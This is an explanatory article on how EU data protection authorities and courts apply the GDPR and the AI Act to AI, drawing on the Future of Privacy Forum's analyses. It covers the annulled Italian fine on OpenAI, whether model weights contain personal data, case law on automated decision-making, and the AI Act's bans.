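# The Future of Privacy Forum on the EU AI Act and the GDPR's application to AI

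## What is the Future of Privacy Forum, and why does it treat AI as a matter for data protection law?

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation in Washington, D.C., that analyses privacy law and, increasingly, the law on artificial intelligence. Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2008, and it also has offices in Brussels and Singapore. It has no enforcement powers. Its staff publish analyses, comment on draft rules, and bring company privacy officers together with regulators and academics. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes it as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

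FPF has more than 220 member organisations, including leading companies, and provides their privacy staff with legislative tracking, compliance analysis and meetings with their peers. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support its work on young people and education, and the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy fund a research network on privacy-preserving data analysis. The annual report lists these supporters but not FPF's total income or the share that companies contribute.

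In 2024 FPF opened a Center for AI, and the founding members of its leadership council included employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Scorza was one of four board members present that November when the authority adopted its decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024). Members have a stake in how regulators interpret the laws that FPF explains, though none of this shows that they steer its legal analysis.

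Jules Polonetsky, the chief executive, was chief privacy officer at the advertising company DoubleClick, which Google later bought, and then at AOL. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, the vice president for global policy, leads the work on EU law. According to her Future of Privacy Forum staff page, she coordinates FPF's offices and partners in Brussels, Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi. She previously worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Her doctorate was on people's rights over their personal data under EU law.

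### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A customer record is personal data, and so is a newspaper article about a named councillor. The GDPR applies even to information that anyone can read online. Responsibility falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A company that gathers web pages to train a language model is a controller for any personal data in them.

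A controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data. The GDPR lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and "legitimate interests". AI developers tend to rely on legitimate interests for training data because asking everyone on the web for consent is impractical. That ground holds only if the developer has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. Those people can ask what data a controller holds about them, have errors corrected, object to the processing and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Separate rules restrict automated decisions with serious effects, and FPF has published a long report on such decisions.

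Data protection authorities (DPAs), independent public bodies in each member state, enforce the GDPR. A DPA can investigate a controller, order it to change or stop its processing, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The controller can then challenge the decision in a national court. The DPAs sit together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common opinions and settles disputes among them.

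Under the "one-stop shop" for companies that operate across borders, the DPA of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads, and the others cooperate with it. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national DPA can act against it. This rule was later decisive in the best-known GDPR case on generative AI.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but must meet detailed requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The main duty for chatbots and some other limited-risk systems is transparency, meaning that people should be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam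 filters, count as minimal risk and are subject to almost no duties under the Act. General-purpose models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, have their own rules.

Duties also depend on role. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. The software firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the employer is normally a GDPR controller too because it decides to run applicants' data through the tool. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to amend the Act. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) presented the deal as an acknowledgment that the original text had caused major problems in practice.

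### Data protection authorities as the first regulators of generative AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the AI Act was still a draft. Zanfir-Fortuna argued in a 2023 article, *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*, that DPAs had acted first. Developers need immense amounts of data, including personal data, to train and run these systems, so data protection law applied to them from the start. DPAs were already asking what legal ground developers had for training, what they told people about it, and how anyone could correct a false statement a chatbot had made about them. She presented the argument to AI researchers in a 2024 keynote in Vancouver, "Unregulated? Think Again".

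Her thesis fits the Italian case well, at least in its opening months. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's DPA, issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, the Garante objected to the breach, and also cited doubts about the legal ground for processing, poor information for the people concerned, and the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

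On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban. OpenAI told the Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) that the Garante did so after the company had supplied information and offered to cooperate. The same decision ordered measures including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. So the Garante suspended the ban because of what OpenAI had promised to do, without finding that ChatGPT now complied with the law. Theodore Christakis, a law professor on FPF's board of directors, writes in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that within weeks OpenAI had put in place a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and an age-verification system.

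The Garante kept investigating, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public awareness campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, trained its models without first identifying a legal ground, given people too little information, had no system for checking ages, and failed to run an earlier campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

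### How the fine fell

On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla of the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante lacked the competence to decide, and did not examine the other nine. The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI committed the infringements.

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before the Garante fined OpenAI. The Garante argued that the one-stop shop did not cover the infringements it had punished, because they had ended before the recognition. It said it had sent the Irish commission the files on those that were still going on.

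The judge countered this with a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that acquire an EU establishment while a case is under way. In it, the EDPB wrote that a pending case passes to the DPA of the new home country, and that competence becomes fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision. The EDPB also wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The Garante took this as a limit on the opinion's scope, but the judge thought "mainly" implied that the opinion could cover finished infringements too. She also saw a practical problem with the Garante's reading, because if competence depended on whether an infringement had ended, a court would have to examine the merits just to find out which authority was allowed to examine them. She noted that other DPAs had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

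*Establish, Then Escape?*, a June 2026 critique from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, disputes this, arguing that the court never showed how Ireland could gain competence over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If neither Italy nor Ireland can act, no authority can pursue possible infringements from that period. The critique gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. On the Rome court's logic, DeepSeek could defeat all of those cases by obtaining recognition for an EU office a month before the first fine. The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). It says the case moves to the Irish authority, which will presumably consider the merits.

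Which of them is right depends on how far the 2019 opinion reaches. If it covers finished infringements, as the judge held, competence over them passes to Ireland. If it covers only continuing ones, the Garante was competent all along. Finished infringements would be left without a competent authority if an Irish court took the narrow view after an Italian court had taken the broad one. That could well happen, because the opinion is not binding law. The EDPB's own ChatGPT taskforce, in a May 2024 footnote that Christakis quotes, wrote only of transferring cases on infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, would settle the question.

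### Cases opened, changes obtained, sanctions upheld

Christakis wrote his review days after the annulment, before the court had published its reasons, and his remark that the ruling "overturns the substance" of the Garante's decision turned out to be wrong. His wider count does not depend on it. In the spring of 2023 DPAs in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT. Three years later none of them had published a final decision on the launch period. Italy had published one, and it was gone. (The count is of cases about ChatGPT's launch. The Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported.)

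Fines are rare under the GDPR, whatever the technology. According to EDPB figures cited by PPC Land, 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. Courts also annul large fines for reasons unrelated to AI. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely upheld the findings of infringement.

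DPAs have had more success in getting companies to change their practices. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta went ahead nearly a year later, with better notices, an improved way to object, and filters on what its models produce. In August 2024 the same authority went to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in place when Christakis wrote.

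All this supports Zanfir-Fortuna's 2023 thesis if "regulating" means making developers alter their products. It does not show that DPAs set rules for the whole industry. Meta's concessions bind only Meta, and a smaller developer can learn little from them about whether its own training is lawful. The Italian decision on whether OpenAI's training was lawful no longer stands.

The authorities have not become less ambitious. In February 2026, after millions of sexualised images made with Grok had circulated on X, authorities from 61 jurisdictions issued a joint statement on AI-generated intimate images of real people. Jahangir (2026), in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, reports its main points as being that image generators must comply with existing data protection and privacy law, and that making such images without consent can be a crime in many jurisdictions.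 The statement does not oblige the authorities to act together, but Zanfir-Fortuna told Jahangir that it showed their will to act and that voluntary cooperation had worked before.

She was frank about the limits of enforcement. Several European DPAs had fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that claimed to have no presence in Europe. She called the outcome a cautionary tale, saying enforcement is "virtually impossible" without help from authorities in the company's own country. Most big AI developers do have an EU presence, she added, which brings them under the one-stop shop and its mandatory cooperation. Three weeks later, a drawback of that arrangement emerged when the Court of Rome overturned the Italian fine against OpenAI because the company had set up in Ireland.

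### Does a trained model contain personal data?

DPAs' authority over AI also depends on whether a model itself contains personal data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. It is agreed that the training data include personal data and that a chatbot's answers can too, but disputed whether the weights contain any. If they do, anyone who stores a copy of the model is processing personal data, people could ask for their data to be erased from the model, and a DPA could in principle order a developer to delete the model. If they do not, the GDPR applies to the training and the answers but not to the stored model. Hamburg's DPA took the second position in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, but no information about any particular person.

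The Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common answer, and the board gave one in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. It wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through ordinary queries, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. DPAs assess each model individually.

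Most commentators on this answer had argued about the criteria. In *2026: A Year at the Crossroads for Global Data Protection and Privacy* (2026), Zanfir-Fortuna found it odder that the EDPB had classified the model as a whole instead of asking which pieces of information inside it relate to whom. She suggested that the board may have begun, intentionally or not, to move from regulating items of personal data to regulating "personal" models. It had not explored what such a model would mean for individual rights. She also observed that regulators had apparently not used the opinion in any action during 2025.

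The shift looks smaller if one considers the test rather than the label, because a DPA deciding whether a model is anonymous must still ask whether someone could extract a person's data from it. Her worry about rights is harder to answer. A developer can find and delete a row in a database, but a set of weights has no comparable row, and a finding that the model is not anonymous does not tell the developer what to erase. The opinion did have at least some use in supervision short of a formal decision, since the Irish authority had requested it while Meta's training was on hold, and Meta revised its plans in the same period.

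A copyright case revived the question for her. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, in its suit against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained and fixed in the model weights", which made the model a copy of them under copyright law. If a court can find a lyric in the weights, the reasoning goes, it might also find a person's data there.

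The Munich ruling undercuts the general claim that model weights hold only statistics and never content, but applying it to personal data needs care. The copyright question was whether a copy of a work existed, and the judges had evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics. Models memorise repeated text most readily, and well-known lyrics appear on the web many times, unlike details about a private person mentioned on two pages. GEMA lost the claim closest to data protection, which was that ChatGPT violated the artists' personal rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. The law firm MME (2026) reports that the court did not consider this a serious enough infringement.

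OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it disagreed with the ruling, which it said concerned "a limited set of lyrics", and it appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day, the Munich Regional Court again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the AI music company Suno, as the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The Suno judgment is not final either.

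## When does the GDPR restrict decisions made by machines?

The GDPR clearly applies when an organisation uses software to decide something about a person, whether or not the model's weights contain personal data, because the software takes in that person's data and produces a judgement about them. Article 22 adds a stricter rule for some automated decision-making (ADM). France's first data protection law contained a similar provision in the late 1970s, as did the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Authorities rarely enforced these earlier rules, according to the overview of an FPF study that ComplexDiscovery republished as *Serving Mankind?*.

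Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, software makes it alone, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The software may make the decision by profiling, which means evaluating or predicting things such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: a website that automatically refuses a credit application, and recruitment software that rejects candidates without any human involvement. A film recommendation is just as automated, but it would not normally affect anyone that much.

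An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let people obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The controller still needs an ordinary legal ground.

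### FPF's 2022 study

In May 2022 FPF published *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, in which Sebastião Barros Vale, then its EU policy counsel, and Zanfir-Fortuna examined how courts and DPAs had applied these rules. They drew on more than 70 cases from 18 states of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Nineteen were court rulings, and the rest were DPA documents, which included opinions and general guidance as well as enforcement decisions, so not every case was a dispute. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna call a decision that meets all the conditions of Article 22 "qualifying ADM".

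Under EDPB guidance, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposes. The study found that authorities look at the whole organisation around the employee. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's slide presentation of their findings, lists what matters: whether the employee has the authority and competence to change the result, how the reporting lines and chain of approval work, what the internal procedures require, and whether training covers anything beyond the algorithm's recommendation.

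One example is a Portuguese university that used proctoring software to monitor students during exams. A follow-up post from November 2022, Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, discusses the Portuguese data protection authority's decision against the university, along with court cases about Dutch gun-licence applicants and Austrian jobseekers. It concludes that a decision can count as solely automated even when a person has the power and competence to make the final call, if that person lacks clear instructions or training on when to follow the software and why. A lecturer who sees only that the software has flagged a student may be free to clear the student, but has little to base that decision on.

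Later guidance supports this view. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's DPA (AEPD) recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is more sceptical about human review itself, arguing in *TechDispatch 2/2025* that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic.

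### How the Uber and Ola cases ended

FPF's main examples on significant effects come from the Amsterdam District Court's 2021 judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to FPF, the court considered how sensitive the data or inferences were, whether the effects were temporary or permanent, whether they influenced drivers' conduct or choices, and how much money drivers stood to lose.

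The drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. The Ola judgment was the first in which a court required an organisation to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision under the GDPR, according to the academic blog EU Law Analysis (2021). In another case, Uber had accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost them a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023). But the District Court found that these decisions were not fully automated, so it denied the drivers information about the algorithm.

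The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. Uber argued that employees had checked the algorithm's decisions, but the judges found their reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the London barristers at Fountain Court Chambers. The court ruled the same day on two other cases, in which drivers had asked about Uber's matching and pricing systems and, according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023), about the fraud probability score that Ola gave them. Metikoš (2023) concludes in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the requests across the three cases.

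The appeal judges also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information needed to explain a decision. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The appeal supports FPF's general account, since the judges looked beyond the formal presence of a reviewer, as FPF said authorities were doing. But it also makes the study out of date on the Uber deactivations themselves. The study is also out of date on a Dutch ruling from September 2021, which held that Uber's drivers were employees, partly because algorithms assigned their rides and set their pay. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected blanket employee status for the drivers in January 2026.

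### Protection outside Article 22

Italy's Garante fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho over the algorithms that managed their riders. One reason was that neither company had checked whether its automated decisions and the data behind them were accurate. FPF pointed out that Article 22's list of safeguards does not mention such checks.

In Deliveroo's case, the Garante also applied Italian labour law, which forbids platforms from reducing people's work because they declined jobs. Deliveroo's algorithm had excluded some riders for this reason, so the Garante found a breach of the GDPR's principle that processing must be lawful. A labour court in Bologna had already ruled against Deliveroo in December 2020 because its ranking algorithm, "Frank", penalised absences regardless of whether the rider was ill or on strike. That court did not decide whether Article 22 applied. The study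 covers both cases in its chapter *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*.

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's main conclusion from such cases is that the GDPR protects people against harmful ADM even where Article 22 does not apply. Sometimes the controller has no valid legal ground. In February 2020 a court in Marseille annulled a plan for facial recognition at the entrances of two schools because the pupils' consent was not free and badge checks would have been enough. In other cases the problem is fairness. The Dutch DPA found a system for detecting childcare benefit fraud discriminatory because it considered claimants' dual nationality. Transparency rules helped a man in Iceland find out that his credit score had fallen because of recent default entries and his stake in a company on the default register. The study's *Conclusion* also cites a Hungarian bank that the country's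 DPA fined over emotion-recognition software, although the DPA found no automated decision.

The cases support the conclusion, but protection is weaker outside Article 22. FPF acknowledged that a controller whose decisions fall outside the article has no duty to provide human intervention or a way to contest the result. The person affected can still demand the correction of inaccurate data, such as a wrong address. Most courts and DPAs also held that people were entitled to detailed information about a system's logic only when Article 22 applied. Austria's DPA was an exception and ordered a company to explain a marketing score.

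The study also cannot show how often the GDPR protects people in practice. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna worked from publicly available documents released up to April 2022. People who never learn that software scored them are unlikely to complain, and such a collection misses complaints that a DPA closes without publishing anything. Twelve of the 30 EEA states do not appear in it. The overview's statement that authorities have "effectively applied" the GDPR in ADM cases is accurate for the cases it describes. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many automated decisions organisations make and how many of those break the law.

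Outcomes also varied between countries. Spain's DPA fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using facial recognition in 48 shops to look for two people whom a court had banned. Denmark's DPA let the football club Brøndby screen everyone entering its stadium for about 50 banned spectators, subject to safeguards such as encryption and clear signs. This may partly be because the authorities differed on what they accepted as a substantial public interest. The Danish DPA accepted the safety of spectators, while a Barcelona court had held that there was no specific basis in Spanish law for Mercadona's system.

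FPF took the argument beyond Europe in "The thin red line", a paper by Katerina Demetzou, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna that won a Council of Europe prize in 2023. Its first part draws on European enforcement to argue that DPAs have used the GDPR's other principles, rights and duties where a decision fell short of the "solely automated" threshold. The second part compares the laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. All six apply to automated processing generally and contain strong transparency and fairness requirements, and all except Colombia's have a specific provision on ADM. In FPF's 2023 notice of the award, Zanfir-Fortuna called these duties more pressing than possible future AI laws because they already applied to existing systems. For the six countries, though, the paper mainly compares what the laws provide, which is weaker evidence of protection than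 the European decisions.

### A credit score can be a decision

When the study appeared, authorities disagreed about credit scoring. FPF reported that in 2014, before the GDPR, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that a score was not an automated decision if a human still had to make the final one. It also reported that a court in Wiesbaden doubted the ruling and had referred the question to the CJEU.

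The Wiesbaden case concerned a woman who could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its business customers made the actual decisions. The Hesse DPA rejected her complaint.

In December 2023 the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, or that granting credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers. Verfassungsblog (2023) explained that the difficult step was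 treating the score as the decision.

The judges took that step because, if the bank alone were treated as making the decision, the agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information. In practice, Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the credit agency must comply with Article 22, not just the lender.

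The CJEU also called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which a controller can infringe even if the person affected never invokes it. FPF had reported in 2022 that DPAs read the article this way, and the court confirmed it. (The Commission has since proposed to amend the article.)

In November 2022, FPF wrote that courts and DPAs had generally not considered predictions and recommendations to be fully automated decisions. But since the SCHUFA judgment, a prediction can qualify even when a bank employee formally makes the final decision. The 2022 study's criteria for human involvement are still useful, but they now also help to determine how heavily the bank relies on the score.

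The court set no threshold for "strongly". Near-automatic refusal is enough, and a score that a lender barely looks at presumably is not, but most lenders probably fall somewhere in between. An agency's duties also depend on how its customers use the score, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another.

### The right to an explanation

Another pending case that FPF had flagged in 2022 concerned what "meaningful information" about an automated decision includes, and whether a company can withhold it as a trade secret. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received a sufficient explanation,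 but she struggled to have the ruling enforced.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The controller must do this even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

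A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the DPA or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

The judgment largely confirmed what FPF had found in DPA practice. FPF had distinguished the general notice that controllers must give in advance from the explanation of a particular decision that people can demand through an access request. Austrian and Icelandic DPAs had already required such explanations for scores. The CJEU endorsed that right and added that the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It did not settle the disagreement FPF had noted over profiling outside Article 22, because it ruled only on automated decisions covered by that article. The GDPR requires this information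 "at least in those cases", which is compatible with the Austrian DPA's broader view.

### One refused loan, before and after

Suppose a woman applies to a German bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency scores her 78 out of 100, and the bank refuses. An employee signs the refusal letter, but the bank turns down almost everyone who scores below 85.

Under the 2014 German ruling, the agency could say it had only supplied information, and the bank could say its employee had made the decision. On that view there was no Article 22 decision, so neither company needed an exception. The applicant could ask for her data and have errors corrected. If the bank's software had sent the refusal without any human involvement, Article 22 would have applied to the bank. The bank could have argued that the decision was necessary for the loan contract, but only if it had used relevant data. In 2019 Finland's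 DPA rejected a lender's automatic upper age limit because age alone does not show whether someone can pay. Even with relevant data, the bank might have been unable to explain a score that the agency had calculated.

Since the SCHUFA judgment, the agency makes an Article 22 decision when it produces the 78, because the bank relies so heavily on it. The agency now needs an exception of its own, and none fits easily:

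- **Contract.** The loan would be between the applicant and the bank. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the agency could argue that the loan counts, but it would have to show that automated scoring was necessary for it. The CJEU did not rule on this.
- **Explicit consent.** The applicant must be free to refuse, which is doubtful if refusing means that she cannot get a loan.
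- **Legal authorisation.** Germany has a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was compatible with EU law, since it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that court to decide. Any such law must also include safeguards, among them human intervention and the right to challenge the decision.

If no exception applies, the agency is breaking the law whether or not the applicant complains.

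If she asks for an explanation, the agency must now give her one she can follow. It might tell her that an unpaid phone bill from 2023 lowered her score, and without it she would have scored 88. She could then check whether the bill was hers, have the entry corrected if it was not, and challenge the score. The agency could ask to keep its exact weights secret, but it would have to show them to the DPA or a court.

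If the bank's employee also studies the applicant's payslips and regularly approves people with scores below 85, the bank no longer draws strongly on the score, and Article 22 probably applies to neither company. The applicant can still see and correct her data and question the legal ground for using it, but she cannot rely on Article 22 to demand that someone at the agency review her score.

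## What does the AI Act ban, and what happens where it overlaps with the GDPR?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR allows exceptions. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of eight blog posts from early 2026, examines the prohibited practices and compares them with existing EU law. The posts rely heavily on the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which are not binding. The CJEU makes the final decision on what Article 5 means.

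The original version of Article 5 prohibits:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work and in education
- using biometric data to sort people by certain sensitive characteristics
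- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025.

### Practices, not technologies

FPF first points out that Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies. For example, an employer may not use a camera to judge whether its drivers are angry, but may use one to detect when they are falling asleep.

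AI credit scoring of individuals is illegal under the AI Act if it counts as social scoring, and high-risk otherwise. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unfair treatment, for instance because the data come from an unrelated part of their lives. A score based on income and missed repayments would normally be high-risk, while one that marked applicants down for the people they associate with might be illegal. FPF points out that a lender that complies with the AI Act can still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

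The distinction matters less for a product with only one use. Seven of the eight bans cover selling a system or putting it into service as well as using it, so a company cannot sell a tool in the EU if its only use is one of those seven practices.

The Commission considers that the bans in Article 5 also cover general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and that providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way. Article 5 does not mention general-purpose systems, but it refers to "an AI system" without qualification, which includes them. FPF nevertheless describes the Commission's view as an extension of the article. The Commission's more significant step was to make providers responsible for likely misuse by their customers. FPF adds that the same reading could cover AI agents.

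FPF also finds an inconsistency in the rules on AI that organisations build for themselves. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. Yet the Commission's guidelines count "in-house development or deployment" as putting a system into service, so in-house development seems to be both exempt and covered. FPF asks the Commission to clarify this.

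The Act largely resolves the problem by defining "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, to a deployer or "for own use". Suppose a retailer builds software to read its cashiers' emotions. The work is exempt while programmers are writing the code, but the retailer breaks the law when it switches the software on in a shop. A trial on real cashiers would not be exempt either, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The inconsistency is smaller than FPF suggests, because only the guidelines' word "development" goes beyond the Act.

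### Predicting who will commit a crime

The ban on crime prediction covers AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a criminal offence, but only if the assessment rests solely on profiling, on personality traits and characteristics, or on both. In its fourth post, FPF explains that the ban exists because the authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on what software predicts, and connects this with the presumption of innocence.

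The Act bans police from using software that flags a man as a likely burglar only because people of similar age, debts and neighbourhood have offended more often. If officers have found his fingerprints in a burgled house, they may use AI to support their own assessment of his involvement, because they are starting from objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. That system would be high-risk. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile, since the Commission requires any additional elements to be "real, substantial, and meaningful".

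FPF compares the role of human assessment here with the GDPR's right to human intervention. The comparison is useful, but "solely" has a different meaning in each law. In Article 22 of the GDPR, it concerns whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision, while in the AI Act it concerns what the assessment is based on. An officer could spend an hour reviewing the man's profile, but with no other evidence, the assessment would still be based solely on profiling.

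Much crime prediction remains legal because the ban does not cover forecasts for neighbourhoods, predictions of administrative offences, or most risk assessments of companies. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, but it does apply to a system sold for both national security and policing. The ban applies to private companies mainly when they act for law enforcement or when the law requires them to assess the risk of crime, as banks must for money laundering.

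FPF illustrates the dangers of risk scores with OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. Article 5 was not applied in this case, and whether its ban would cover such a tool depends on how far the tool relies on a person's actual criminal record.

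### Reading emotions at work

FPF's sixth post covers the ban on AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that such systems have a weak scientific basis and that employees and students are in a vulnerable position. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban also protects job applicants. It reads the exceptions for medical and safety purposes narrowly. The medical exception does not cover monitoring staff for burnout, and the safety exception does not cover preventing fraud.

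Hungary's DPA had dealt with a similar practice under the GDPR in 2022. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse recorded customer service calls, including the emotions of customers and employees. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions and bring its processing into line with the GDPR. It considered AI emotion recognition a high risk to fundamental rights. It also held that the bank had to weigh its interests against those of its employees separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

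The AI Act addresses the concern behind that decision by banning emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers therefore no longer have to weigh their interests against those of their staff. FPF concludes that the ban is consistent with earlier DPA case law, though its post discusses only this one decision on emotion recognition.

For customers, the Hungarian order went further than the AI Act's ban. The Act treats analysing callers' emotions as high-risk, but the detailed requirements for such systems do not apply until December 2027, so the GDPR is the main constraint until then. Software that analyses a whole call may also pick up the employee's emotions. The Commission's guidelines address this only briefly, requiring sufficient safeguards and no tracking of employees. A bank would probably have to restrict the analysis to the caller's side of the recording.

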